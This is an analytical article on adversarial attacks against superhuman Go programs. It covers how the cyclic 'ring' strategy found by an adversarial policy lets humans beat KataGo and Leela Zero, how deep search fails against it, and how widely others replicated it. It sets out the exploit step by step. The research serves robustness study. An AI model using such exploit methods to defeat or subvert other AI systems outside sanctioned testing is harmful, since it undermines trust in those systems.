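An invented example shows how a player can make such a large capture and still lose. Suppose the bot is White, the komi is 7 (a whole number, for simplicity), and White is on course to hold 222 of the board's 361 points to Black's 139. With komi White has 229, a lead of 90. Black then captures a ring of 28 white stones. The ring enclosed eight black stones and four empty points, all of which had been counted for White because the black stones looked dead. The capture saves those stones, so all 40 points go to Black, and White's lead falls by 80 to 10.

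| Invented example | White (bot) | Black (player) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the capture | 229 | 139 | White leads by 90 |
| After 40 intersections change hands | 189 | 179 | White wins by 10 |

Under area scoring, the 40 intersections change the margin by 80 points, which is not enough to overturn White's lead of 90. If the lead had been 70, the same capture would have won the game for Black by 10.

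The player must therefore track both how many intersections the capture will take from the program and how far behind the player can fall elsewhere before then and still win. Judging the second depends on ordinary Go skill, and is probably where a 6 dan has the biggest advantage over a weaker player who knows the same trick. It also suggests that a program could survive the strategy without judging rings correctly if it built a large enough lead before the capture, as JBXKata005 did once in 15 games.

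### Giving the bot three, five and nine stones

Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 handicaps of three, five and nine stones, and won at each. Wang and colleagues don't say how many games he played at each handicap, but even one win at nine stones would be hard to attribute to luck.

Nine stones is the traditional maximum handicap in Go. Each stone makes up for roughly one rank, so a 6 dan would normally give nine stones to a player of about 4 kyu, a reasonably experienced club player who would have almost no hope in an even game. Komi makes up for being half a move behind, so a full extra move at the start is worth about twice the komi, or 13 points. Nine stones with the opponent moving first are worth roughly eight and a half extra moves, which gives a rough estimate of 110 points. That is more than the 80 points gained by the capture in the invented example.

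Pelrine gave JBXKata005 a nine-stone handicap and won. Going by rank, the bot should have given him stones, at least three if his 6 dan and its 9 dan are on the same scale. Taken literally, the win would put him nine ranks above a 9 dan, at 18 dan, a rank that doesn't exist. Zen and Crazy Stone, two earlier programs, beat 9 dan professionals with handicaps of four or five stones when the programs still played at amateur level. JBXKata005 was far stronger and had nearly twice as many stones, but it lost to an amateur.

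In the nine-stone game, the bot played Black and had nine stones on the board before Pelrine made the first move. Wang and colleagues comment on the game at several points.

By move 38 he was setting up the inside group. This was slightly harder than usual, because the bot had the area surrounded from the start. A ring with friendly stones on every side is probably also harder to isolate than one formed in open space.

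By move 141 Pelrine had closed the outer wall, but it was full of defects. Wang and colleagues judge that the bot could easily have lived inside the wall or captured some of the key stones in it. These moves were not difficult by the standards of a 9 dan. The bot played none of them in its remaining 43 turns, although the ring must have been beyond saving for the last few. Pelrine captured the ring at move 227, and the bot resigned.

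A large lead can protect a program from this kind of attack. At one stage of training, Wang and colleagues noticed that the adversary was winning less often against an early, much weaker KataGo network even as it improved against later ones. The weak network didn't seem any better at detecting the danger, but when it was far ahead it played many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group under attack. With nine extra stones, JBXKata005 had a large enough lead to defend everywhere. But a stronger program is better at recognizing unnecessary defensive moves, so it skips them, and because it misjudges rings, it skips necessary ones there too.

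### What the newspapers reported

The games became widely known in February 2023 through a report in the *Financial Times*, which other outlets retold. The retellings agree with the team's record on the score but differ from it on the player and the opponent. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* described Pelrine as one level below the top amateur ranking, which fits 6 dan if the scale ends at 7 dan, as amateur scales often do. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* called him a strong amateur. Both presented FAR AI as a firm whose program had found the weakness and Pelrine as the player who used it, without mentioning that he had worked on the project. Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of current AI, did mention it in *David beats Go-liath*.

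| Account | The player | His link to the research | Opponent in the 15 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vice | Amateur, one level below the top | Not mentioned | KataGo |
| Engadget | Strong amateur | Not mentioned | KataGo |
| Marcus | Strong amateur | Co-author of the paper | "A top AI system" |
| Wang and colleagues | Go expert | Co-author of the paper | JBXKata005, a custom KataGo bot |

Pelrine's wins are real whatever his role in the research, but that role affects what they show about how easy the strategy is to learn. A stranger winning 14 of 15 games after reading a short description would be much stronger evidence that it is easy than the same result from a 6 dan who had spent part of a research project analyzing the adversary's games. Marcus wrote that Adam Gleave, who managed the project, had taught Pelrine the strategy. According to the paper, Pelrine learned it from the adversary's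 game records and explained those games to the rest of the team.

Naming KataGo as the loser, as PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* also did, is a smaller inaccuracy, because JBXKata005 did run on KataGo. But it omits that a third party had set up the bot, with settings that nobody has published. RobertJasiek had started his thread because the *Financial Times* article left him unsure which program Pelrine had beaten.

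The explanations of the trick were less accurate. Vice and Engadget both wrote that Pelrine made a large loop of his own stones around one of the program's groups while distracting it with moves elsewhere. That describes the outer wall but leaves out the ring, which consists of the program's stones. Players often surround big groups in Go, and programs normally handle this well unless the group forms a closed ring. "Distracting" is also misleading, because a program that already rates its ring as safe will play elsewhere anyway.

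Pelrine told Engadget that the strategy was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn, and Engadget added that a decent amateur could use it. Vice said that even intermediate players could. Both claims may well be true, but Pelrine's own games couldn't test them, because he was a 6 dan and had helped work out the strategy.

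## The games against KataGo and Leela Zero with deep search

Nobody has published which network JBXKata005 ran or how many visits it made per move. Pelrine's 14 wins could therefore have come from an odd set-up, or from a search too shallow to correct the network's mistakes. But he also played against programs with known settings, beating KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move and winning six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096.

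### The win over KataGo

For this game KataGo ran the network b18c384nbt-uec, which Wu had trained for a tournament and only recently released. FAR AI expected it to be at least as strong as the 2022 network the adversary had attacked. Pelrine again had no help beyond his earlier study of the adversary's games.

A rough estimate of KataGo's rating at this setting is 5640, nearly 1,800 points above the best human. The 2022 network has an estimated rating of 4500 at 512 visits, and going from 512 to 100,000 visits takes about 7.6 doublings, counted at 150 points each. By the Elo formula, the best human would win roughly one game in 30,000. Nobody can check this figure, and the true odds could be quite different, but a 6 dan amateur playing ordinary Go would have no realistic chance.

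Pelrine played White, so he made the even-numbered moves. Wang and colleagues comment on four positions. By move 36, Pelrine had set up the inside group in the upper right, towards the middle.

By move 95 Pelrine had arranged the stones so that Black's best move was to fill the remaining gap in the ring. KataGo could still defend the ring afterwards. A strong program is more likely than a weak one to find the best move, so KataGo's strength helped Pelrine at this step.

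By move 122 he had surrounded the ring but could not yet be sure of capturing it. KataGo searched 100,000 visits on each of its 44 turns between then and move 210. Some of those turns probably came after the ring was lost, though Wang and colleagues don't say when that happened. At move 210 none of the black stones in the upper right could avoid capture, and KataGo resigned.

### The win over Leela Zero

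Pelrine played White again. Setting up the inside group took longer this time, until move 61.

After move 95 he could have safely connected his own stones, but he started to enclose the ring instead and left them unconnected. This would have been a serious risk against a strong human, who might have cut the loose stones off and captured them. It was less risky against Leela Zero, because a program that rates its ring as safe has little reason to attack the stones around it.

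The encirclement was complete by move 156. Leela Zero still had about twenty turns to save the ring by capturing one of the groups around it, but did not do so in time. Pelrine captured the ring, and Leela Zero resigned at move 199.

The two games followed much the same timetable as his games on KGS:

| Opponent | Inside group or ring taking shape | Ring surrounded | Program resigned |
|---|---|---|---|
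| KataGo, 100,000 visits | move 36 | move 122 | move 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | move 61 | move 156 | move 199 |
| JBXKata005, even game | move 41 | move 133 | move 237 |
| JBXKata005, nine-stone handicap | move 38 | move 141 | move 227 |

The first two columns give the positions that Wang and colleagues chose to show, so each stage may have been complete a few moves earlier. Four games are too few to compare the timings carefully, but there is no sign that deep search forced Pelrine to change the plan.

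### How much these wins can support

Neither the paper nor FAR AI's notes on the games state how many attempts Pelrine made at 100,000 visits. Tony Wang's forum comment for the team mentions the win over Leela Zero at this setting but not the number of attempts. Computing time would not have stopped Pelrine from trying repeatedly. If ten million visits take a little over an hour per move, 100,000 take about 40 seconds, and KataGo's moves for a whole game would take a little over an hour.

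The wins therefore don't show how often the strategy works against a search this deep. A player with only a 10% chance of winning each game would have a 90% chance of winning at least once in 22 attempts. But the number of attempts hardly weakens the evidence that the flaw persists at 100,000 visits. Even the best human, at one win in 30,000 games, would have only about a 0.3% chance of winning at least one game in 100. Pelrine also won by capturing a ring in the way he had planned, not by an unrelated accident.

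FAR AI lists nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, of which Pelrine won six. The exact 95% confidence interval for his win rate runs from about 30% to 93%, so he might win most games at this setting or lose most of them. He won a smaller share of these games than on KGS, where he won 14 of 15. But if he were equally likely to beat both programs, a gap at least this large would appear about 13% of the time, so nine games are not enough to show that Leela Zero is harder to beat this way.

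Leela Zero is also less certain to be superhuman at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues tested it at 40,000 visits, and it won most of its games against the 2022 KataGo network at 128 visits, which they estimate to be superhuman. With a tenth of the search, Leela Zero would be several hundred Elo points weaker if it scales as KataGo does. It would probably still play at the level of a strong professional, well above a 6 dan amateur. The nine games show that Pelrine could repeatedly beat a second program, but the wins at 100,000 visits are better evidence that a human can beat a superhuman one.

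### The adversary against the same programs

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the adversary could beat programs it had never trained against. They ran Leela Zero's final network with up to 40,000 visits per move and no time limit, and ELF OpenGo's final network with 80,000. They switched off resignation in both. ELF OpenGo had won its 20 games against top professionals with the same amount of search and a weaker network.

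| Player | Opponent and visits | Wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Leela Zero, 40,000 | 8 of 132 | 6.1% | about 3% to 12% |
| Adversary | ELF OpenGo, 80,000 | 5 of 142 | 3.5% | about 1% to 8% |
| Pelrine | Leela Zero, 4,096 | 6 of 9 | 67% | about 30% to 93% |

These results are much worse than the adversary's 97% win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits, but far better than its general strength would predict. In the same forum comment, Wang calculated that a player who won 3.5% of games against the top-rated human would have a rating of about 3245, within the world's top 250. Yet the adversary loses to Wang, who is a novice. He added that it beat Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo by capturing rings, so the wins were not luck.

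In one game on FAR AI's *Transfer*, a page of games from these tests, the adversary played Black and beat Leela Zero by 354.5 points after 625 moves. With a komi of 6.5, Black can reach that margin only by holding all 361 points on the board. FAR AI picked the games on the page to show the adversary's wins, so they don't show how a typical game goes.

### Why the person adapted better

Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo misjudge rings as KataGo does, but the three programs differ in style. In his comments under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu suggested that chance differences in their preferred moves might make a ring easier or harder to form. He thought a bigger reason for the adversary's poor results against the other two was that it had trained specifically to beat KataGo. He expected an adversary trained against either of them to beat that program consistently too.

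Training against a single opponent can produce a plan that depends on that opponent's habits. Suppose the adversary can build a ring in two ways. The first leaves the opponent two replies that spoil the plan, and KataGo sometimes plays one of them. The second leaves ten such replies, but KataGo never plays any of them. Training against KataGo therefore favours the second. Leela Zero may then play one of the ten replies without detecting any threat, because it chooses differently from KataGo among several moves that look winning.

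There is evidence of this kind of fitting even between versions of KataGo. As the earlier passing adversary trained against the 2022 network, its win rate against an older KataGo network fell to about 22%. Wang and colleagues then trained one adversary against each network and found that each did better against its own target, although the newer network was the stronger player.

Another problem was that the adversary's search predicted replies with KataGo's policy network even when the opponent was Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo. The team left it this way because connecting the search to the other programs would have taken a lot of engineering, and Wang was not sure that accurate predictions would have helped.

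At one million visits, KataGo won nine of 50 games against the adversary. Pelrine found that in five of the nine, the adversary had reached a winning position and then let KataGo's ring of stones escape. The researchers returned to the adversary's last winning position in each of those five games and had it predict each of KataGo's replies by simulating KataGo's search. The adversary found a correct move in two of the five positions with 10 simulated visits per reply, in three with 100, in four with 10,000 and in all five with 100,000. So poor predictions alone can make the adversary lose a won game, and its predictions of Leela Zero were probably even worse.

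Pelrine knew what the finished trap had to look like, so he could change the order of his moves after an unexpected reply without using KataGo's network to predict replies. He was also a much better Go player than the adversary, which ranked around 17 kyu in more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS. When the plan went slightly wrong, he could repair a weak wall or win points elsewhere. His better results may come as much from ordinary skill as from a more general understanding of the strategy, and nobody has run an experiment that separates the two. A weaker player with the same understanding would be a useful comparison.

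The size of the gap is also uncertain. Pelrine's nine games were at 4,096 visits, while the adversary faced almost ten times as much search. The easier setting may explain some of his advantage, but the adversary's results against KataGo suggest that it isn't the main reason, since its win rate fell only from 97% to 82% when the search grew about 250-fold. However, each increase in search hurts a weaker attack more, and the adversary's attack was weak against Leela Zero. Pelrine's single win at 100,000 visits can't resolve this without the number of attempts. The team's records contain no games between Pelrine and ELF OpenGo, so the comparison covers only one program.

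### Why more search did not save the programs

Search corrects a network by averaging its values for many future positions. This works well when the network overrates some positions and underrates others, because the errors partly cancel. But if the network rates the ring as safe in nearly every position where the ring is still on the board, the errors don't cancel and the average is wrong too. The search can correct this mistake only by reaching positions at or very near the capture.

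The policy network makes it harder for the search to reach those positions. Defending or attacking a ring that looks safe seems like a waste of a turn, so the network probably gives both moves low probabilities, which leaves them little of the search.

The computing needed to look further ahead also grows quickly. If the search seriously considers five moves at every turn, there are 15,625 sequences of six moves and 390,625 sequences of eight, so looking two moves further takes 25 times as much computing. Going from 1,600 visits to 100,000 would add fewer than three moves of depth, and going from a million to a billion would add about four. A real search does not divide its effort so evenly, but an attacker who makes the capture certain a few moves earlier can still cancel out a very large increase in computing.

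Wang and colleagues gave KataGo more visits in positions from games it had lost and checked whether its top choice was a winning move. Pelrine selected ten positions with a clear right and wrong answer. Each was the last position from which KataGo could still have won a game that it lost to an earlier version of the adversary at 1,600 visits. The researchers also tested six positions in which the capture came only three moves after the mistake.

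| Visits | Winning move chosen, ten positions | Winning move chosen, six positions with a three-move gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

More search helped. In the last of the six positions, KataGo chose the wrong move at one million visits but found the right one at 2.5 million. At 100,000 visits, the setting Pelrine faced, it solved only half of the first ten positions. Those ten positions came from an adversary that had trained against searches of at most 256 visits, and an attacker who prepared for deeper search could create harder positions.

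In the fully trained adversary's wins at 10 million visits, the gap between KataGo's last chance and the capture averaged two moves longer than in the earlier version's wins at 1,600 visits. The gap was only three moves in six of the 25 sampled wins at the lower setting, but at least five in all 25 at the higher setting. Selection could explain part of the difference, since a deep search defeats the shorter traps and those games drop out of a sample of wins. Wang and colleagues think this effect is small, because the adversary still won most of its games at 10 million visits.

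The most extreme test used five positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million visits. The researchers gave it one billion visits to find a move that would save each game, and it chose a losing move in all five. On the consumer hardware mentioned earlier, a search that size would take more than four days per move. The result shows that KataGo can't escape some of these traps with any search a player could run during a game. It doesn't show that a billion visits would usually fail, because the sample was small and came only from games in which a million visits had already failed.

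These tests also help explain why the adversary wins less often against deeper searches. The win rates alone can't show whether KataGo judges rings better, forms fewer of them, or plays moves that differ more from those the adversary's search predicts. In the test positions, the ring already exists and the adversary makes no further moves, so the improvement there must come from better judgement.

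Search also seems to help more once the network has improved. FAR AI later retrained the adversary against KataGo's December 2023 network, which had been trained on ring positions. The retrained adversary won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits but only 27% at 65,536, a much steeper fall than against the 2022 network. If a network detects the danger several moves before the capture, the search doesn't have to look as far ahead.

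## Other players who repeated the strategy

All the human wins with the cyclic strategy described so far were by Pelrine, a 6 dan who had helped to analyse it. Other players soon began to copy it. Their games could show how much skill the strategy needs, but most of the surviving reports of success omit how many games it took.

### The first attempts on the OGS forum

The fullest account is in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, the Online Go Server thread mentioned earlier, which opened when the draft by Wang and colleagues contained only the passing attack. Some Go players dismissed this draft because the attack seemed to rely on quirks of one set of rules, according to *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter. The attack was also hard for people to copy. *Champion Model Is No Go*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a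 novice involved in the research tried the adversary's strategy against KataGo and failed.

The mood changed after the researchers published games in which the adversary captured rings. One player posted a series of diagrams as a "short instruction on how to beat Kata". According to these instructions, you had to surround KataGo's circular group from outside and inside, and KataGo would not even try to defend it. Someone asked whether the poster had tried this and whether it was really that easy. The poster replied that getting KataGo to build a big ring was another question. The first public instructions therefore explained only how to capture a ring, not how to get KataGo to build one, and the poster had apparently not tested them.

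Another player worked out a fuller method from the adversary's games. The attacker lets KataGo build a group that has no small eyes and is so large that losing it would decide the game. Each space inside the group should be big and hold some of the attacker's dead stones, with enough room for them to survive for a while. The attacker then fills the group's liberties from outside. The method doesn't explicitly require a ring, but a group that encloses a large space away from the edge of the board is a ring, so anyone who follows the method will tend to produce one.

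This player tried the strategy in a quick game, and a KataGo bot let a large group die. KataGo's analysis afterwards rated the bot's play there as an enormous mistake. The player still lost, and concluded that next time they would have to watch the rest of the board and make sure the capture was decisive. Pelrine's only loss on KGS also came after he had captured a large group, but he was good enough at ordinary Go that this happened only once in 15 games.

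Later in the OGS thread, a player announced "I did it!" after beating "katabot", a KataGo bot searching 50 playouts per move. They played under Japanese rules with a komi of 6.5. The win could not have come from the passing attack, because under Japanese rules players remove dead stones before counting.

### Checking the rank, the date and the game

The player's rank comes from a single remark by gennan, in a thread that RobertJasiek started on another forum in February 2023. Linking to the OGS thread, gennan wrote that "a 5k player on OGS" had reported a successful attempt two months earlier. Nobody confirmed or corrected this.

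The order of posts in the OGS thread supports the date. The win appears before the news that KataGo's training had begun to include ring positions, a change made in mid-December 2022. A later post mentions a discussion among KataGo's users that opened on 16 December and was still short. So the player probably won by the middle of December, against a network with little or no training on rings. Nobody in the thread had yet mentioned Pelrine's games. The player seems to have learned the strategy from the adversary's published games and other players' posts, without a human example to copy.

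The post links to a record of the game on AI Sensei, a website where people review games with KataGo, so other players could check the claim. Most of the reports in this section don't offer that. The first replies congratulated the player without discussing the moves. One asked whether the player had tried the strategy against a program set to more visits, meaning more search before each move. The next posts were about other things.

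Another user then claimed to have beaten the bot on a 9 by 9 board before turning ten. This may have been a joke, and the post includes no game record. Even if the claim is true, the win probably did not involve rings, since the adversary built them only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

### What a win against 50 playouts can show

A playout is one pass of the search, so 50 playouts are about the same as 50 visits. Nobody has stated which network the bot used. If it was the 2022 network, we can estimate its rating from the ones Wang and colleagues gave for 8 and 512 visits. The estimate is about 3700, roughly 150 points below the best human. The bot would then have won about 30% of its games against that player, so it would not have been superhuman, but it would still have been far too strong for a 5 kyu player. An older or smaller network would have been weaker.

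The player was ten ranks below even Pelrine and would have had almost no chance in ordinary Go. One user in the OGS thread considered an old, small KataGo network with fewer than ten playouts more reliable than a high-dan amateur. That is only an opinion, but it suggests that KataGo with 50 playouts is still far stronger than a kyu player.

The small search makes the strategy much easier. If a program seriously considers five moves at each turn, 50 playouts cover all 30 positions up to two moves ahead but only about one in six of the positions three moves ahead. When KataGo searched 1,600 visits, the adversary's captures came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. Against 50 playouts, a player can probably leave the decisive move until much later. The win is therefore weak evidence that a 5 kyu could make a capture certain early enough to beat a deep search.

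The number of attempts is unknown, so the player's success rate could be almost anything. If the player won at the first attempt, the exact 95% confidence interval for the chance of winning each game is 2.5% to 100%. If the player won after 19 losses, the interval is about 0.1% to 18%.

A player could also beat a 50-playout bot in ordinary play by secretly using the same program with a deeper search, a concern that barely applied to Pelrine's games. Nothing suggests that this player did so, and the game record should show whether the capture of a ring of stones decided the game.

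If the report is accurate, a player of about 5 kyu carried out the whole strategy, from the empty board to a winning capture, against a program that should beat them nearly every time. This is the best evidence that the strategy doesn't require dan-level skill, but it comes from one game, and the player's rank is second-hand information.

### Fox, AI Sensei and the bot operators

Later posts in the OGS thread suggest that the strategy spread to other sites, though the only source is the posts themselves. One player wrote that people seemed to be using it on "Foxy", apparently the Chinese server Fox, but gave no names, ranks or results. Another wrote that someone had beaten bots at AI Sensei. This could well be the 50-playout game, since its record is on that site, so it shouldn't count as a second success.

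The player who mentioned AI Sensei also asked whether anyone had used the strategy against bots on OGS. Someone replied "fixed!" with a smiling face in sunglasses. The reply may have been a joke, or the person may have just updated the OGS bots. The thread contains no clearer statement from a bot operator.

Most operators could do little except install a newer network once Wu had trained one on ring positions. Early on, this didn't help people who ran small networks to save computing power. Wu explained in the thread that all KataGo networks with fewer than 20 blocks (groups of layers) dated from before he began training against known blind spots. Many users also had little reason to update. The user who praised the old network had installed it in February 2020 and kept it because it caught nearly all of their mistakes.

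Tseng and colleagues report that Wu added more positions to KataGo's training as people online found new ring configurations, and the share of self-play games that started from such positions grew from 0.08% to a few tenths of a percent. This is better evidence of activity among players than the remark about Fox, because their discoveries reached the program's developer. It doesn't show how many of them could beat a bot from the first move, since anyone can set up a ring on an analysis board.

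### Wins against other programs

Wang and colleagues state that other people have independently reproduced the human wins, using the strategy to beat KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. Sai is another open-source program, and FineArt belongs to the Chinese company Tencent. If the claim is true for all five programs, the strategy works for people other than Pelrine and against several programs that he is not known to have played. But the paper makes the claim in a single sentence of its reproducibility statement and gives no names, ranks, visit counts, scores or game records. All the human wins with the strategy on FAR AI's site are Pelrine's.

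FAR AI later published a list of programs that cyclic attacks work against, which also includes Golaxy, another Chinese program. The list doesn't separate wins by people from wins by an adversary. The evidence that the attacks work against Golaxy may also be weaker than the list suggests. In a forum comment, Wang described a video on Bilibili, a Chinese video site, that shows Golaxy and FineArt misjudging rings the same way KataGo does. He pointed out that these were only test positions, which don't prove that the strategy works from an empty board. He added that the team had not confirmed the result and was still trying to get access to FineArt.

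The same Bilibili user may also have produced the most impressive replication. Wang wrote in a footnote under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that this person "appears to have replicated" the strategy by hand against various versions of KataGo with a nine-stone handicap. KataGo presumably received the extra stones, as JBXKata005 did in Pelrine's hardest game. Wang linked to a series of videos for checking the claim, but he did not give the player's rank, the number of games or KataGo's visit count.

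The clearest named example is Nick Sibicky, a Go teacher with a popular YouTube channel. *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* describes a video from April 2023 in which he used the strategy to defeat one of the strongest Go programs. His win shows that someone outside the team could learn the method from public material. Since the post describes him as a strong amateur, his win doesn't show that a weak player could do the same. None of these accounts mentions a player from Korea or Japan.

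| Player outside the team | Rank | Program and search | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGS user who tried the fuller recipe | Not stated | KataGo bot, search not stated | Captured a large group but lost |
| OGS user who posted "I did it!" | About 5 kyu, according to gennan | KataGo bot, 50 playouts | One win |
| Nick Sibicky | Strong amateur | A top program, search not stated | One win |
| Bilibili user | Not stated | Several versions of KataGo, nine-stone handicap | Wins, number not stated |
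| Players in the statement by Wang and colleagues | Not stated | Five programs, search not stated | Wins, number not stated |

None of these reports gives the number of attempts, and people who fail have little reason to post about it. The reports would therefore look much the same whether one player in two succeeds or one in fifty.

### How much skill the strategy needs

Published claims about how hard the strategy is to repeat vary. Gleave and colleagues write that it is simple enough to teach to a person, who can then beat the programs unaided. FAR AI calls it "simple enough to be replicated by an amateur human player", which is true of Pelrine, but "amateur" could mean anyone from a beginner to a 7 dan. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* tells its readers, "You personally probably can't," and says the recipe is reliable only for people with good basic Go skills.

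Part of the disagreement comes from assuming that a strategy is easy to win with because it is easy to understand. According to the MetaFilter post, anyone with a basic grasp of Go should be able to follow Sibicky's demonstration, and that seems right. Tseng and colleagues say that people can easily tell novices how to defend against the attack, but an attacker has to carry out the whole plan, while a defender only has to notice that the ring is in danger and save it.

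Some of the program's tendencies make the attack easier. When it calculates that it is far ahead, it often plays small, slack moves, so its lead may stop growing. It also neglects the ring, which gives a slow player time to repair the wall. A 5 kyu can count the liberties in a simple race. The opening stage is probably harder, because the program can spoil the plan by accident and a weaker player will have fewer ways to start again.

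Simply playing badly doesn't help. Several people in the MetaFilter discussion compared the result to poker or other card games in which beginners confuse experts. A user named dfan replied that KataGo "annihilates amateurs" in normal games, and that a player has to try hard and play very artificially to produce the ring.

The evidence suggests that strong amateurs can learn the strategy from public material, and at least one player of around 5 kyu probably used it to beat a bot running a small search. It doesn't show that every amateur can do this. There is no reliable report of a player weaker than 5 kyu winning this way, and no report of a kyu player beating KataGo at a clearly superhuman setting.

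An inexpensive controlled study could settle much of this. Researchers would recruit players at several ranks, say 15 kyu, 5 kyu, 1 dan and 5 dan, and give them the same written instructions and example games. They would record the hours each person studied and every game they played, including practice games. Everyone would play against the same fixed network at the same visit counts, for example 50, 512 and 4,096. The researchers would supervise the players to rule out computer help, and would first have them play a few ordinary games to confirm that they lose without the strategy.

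Twenty games per player at each setting would be a reasonable start. If a player won none of them, the 95% interval for their true win rate would extend up to about 17%. Ten players at each rank would provide 200 games per rank at each setting, enough to estimate a win rate near 50% to within about seven percentage points if the games were independent. They wouldn't be, because some people will pick up the idea faster than others, so adding players would help more than adding games from the same ones. The researchers should also count captured rings separately from wins, to show whether weaker players fail to capture the ring or, like the OGS user with the fuller recipe, capture it and still lose on the rest of the board.

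## A novice beats the program that beats KataGo

A program that beats KataGo in 97% of games might simply be very good at Go. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* says its writer at first assumed this about the adversary, and also assumed that no person could copy its play. Wang and colleagues needed to rule it out, because a more efficient training method might one day produce a stronger player than KataGo with a fraction of the compute, and they would hesitate to call that an attack. To show that the adversary was exploiting a specific weakness, they needed a third player who could beat it but had no chance against KataGo. Tony Wang, the novice on the team, was a good candidate.

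### Tony Wang's four games

Wang played the cyclic adversary twice and the earlier passing adversary twice, taking each colour once against each. Both programs used 600 visits per move, the same as in most of their games against KataGo. FAR AI lists the results:

| Opponent | Wang's colour | Length in moves | Wang won by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic adversary | White | 194 | 65.5 points |
| Cyclic adversary | Black | 253 | 36.5 points |
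| Passing adversary | White | 428 | 314.5 points |
| Passing adversary | Black | 473 | 253.5 points |

The passing adversary lost almost the whole board. When it lost as Black by 314.5 points, with a komi of 6.5, it held at most 26 of the 361 points. The adversary's trick works only if its opponent passes while stray stones remain in the opponent's territory. Both games lasted more than 400 moves, probably because Wang kept removing those stones instead of passing.

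The games against the cyclic adversary were closer. A Black win by 36.5 points means a count of about 202 to 159, an ordinary result between two weak players. KataGo typically builds a huge lead against this adversary, then loses it when the adversary captures the ring. Wang's lead was smaller, but he evidently avoided such a capture.

Wang won both of his games against the cyclic adversary, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 16% to 100% for his win rate. That range is far too wide to measure how much better he is, but a program with more general skill than KataGo would almost never lose to a novice. Adam Gleave, who managed the project, later said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that the team had beaten its adversaries "fairly easily".

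But Wang was an unusually well-informed novice. He had invented the adversary's search method and knew that the adversary would try to capture a ring. A better test would need opponents who had not built the program.

### Adversary 0

The researchers put the cyclic adversary on the KGS server for a month under the name Adversary 0. It played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, 25 grades below the 9 dan of JBXKata005, the bot that Pelrine beat. According to Wang and colleagues, these games reproduced the findings that the adversary could use the cyclic strategy against other bots and that novices could beat the adversary.

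The bot's rank is approximate. People could play it repeatedly and learn its habits, which would lower its rank. But any wins over strong bots that counted towards the rank would have raised it, so the bot may have been even weaker against people than its rank suggests. Neither effect is likely to give a strong player a rank of 17 kyu.

The researchers acknowledge a more serious flaw in these tests. The adversary's search depends on predicting the opponent's replies, and even against people it made those predictions using the 2022 KataGo network without search. It therefore predicted that people would neglect a threatened ring, as KataGo does.

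FAR AI predicts that the adversary would have lost to Wang even with an accurate model of how he plays, because its attack transfers poorly even between versions of KataGo. The finished adversary beats the recent networks but does badly against a very early one, even though the early network is much weaker. If the adversary's search used the early network's own policy to predict its moves in those games, as it normally would, then accurate predictions weren't enough to make the attack work.

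This argument is indirect, because it uses an early KataGo network in place of a person, and nobody has tested the adversary with a model of a human player. Better predictions did help the adversary in some games against KataGo, where it had trapped a ring and then let it escape. But they would help much less against someone who defends the ring in time, because the adversary would then have to win by ordinary play, which its training did little to encourage. A fairly simple direct test would be to train a network to imitate players of around 17 kyu, let the adversary's search use it, and see whether the adversary's rank improves.

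### Why no single rating fits

The adversary wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, which by the Elo formula puts it about 620 points above KataGo. KataGo's rating at that setting is about 4950, based on an estimate of 4500 at 512 visits plus 150 points for each of the three doublings in visits. The adversary's results against KataGo therefore suggest a rating of about 5570, more than 1,700 points above the best human.

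Its results against people suggest something very different. To put a 17 kyu player on the same scale, we can use the European Go Federation's rating system, for which Wang and colleagues give the formula. If players A and B have ratings *G<sub>A</sub>* and *G<sub>B</sub>*, A's chance of winning is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{3300-G_A}{3300-G_B}\right)^7}$$

A 2 dan is rated about 2200 and a player between 10 and 11 kyu about 1050, so each rank is worth roughly 100 points and a 17 kyu is rated about 400. Ilya Shikshin, then the top European professional, was rated 2830. The formula gives a 17 kyu about one chance in 340,000 of beating him, equivalent to an Elo gap of about 2,210 points. Shikshin's rating on goratings.org was 2979, so a 17 kyu would be rated about 770 on that scale.

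The two estimates for the adversary are therefore 5570 and 770. The second is extrapolated across an enormous gap and could easily be wrong by several hundred points, but no plausible error would explain the difference between the two. If the higher rating were right, a 17 kyu player would beat the adversary about once in a trillion games, but on KGS, players of that rank beat it about half the time.

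More games wouldn't resolve this, because the problem is in the arithmetic of ratings. Call the ratings of the adversary, KataGo and a 17 kyu novice *R<sub>A</sub>*, *R<sub>K</sub>* and *R<sub>N</sub>*. Whatever numbers we choose, the gaps around the loop must cancel:

$$(R_A-R_K)+(R_K-R_N)+(R_N-R_A)=0$$

To match the results, the first gap would have to be about 620, the second about 4,180, and the third about zero, since the adversary and the novice are evenly matched. These add up to about 4,800 rather than zero, so no three ratings can fit all the results.

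A rating program would still rate these players, but their ratings would depend on who played whom. In a simpler loop of three players, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 97% of games. If they all play each other equally often, each wins half of its games. The program therefore gives them equal ratings and predicts a 50% chance for every pairing, when the actual chances are 97% and 3%. Similarly, the adversary would be at the top of a server where it played only KataGo, but it was ranked 17 kyu on a server where it mostly played people.

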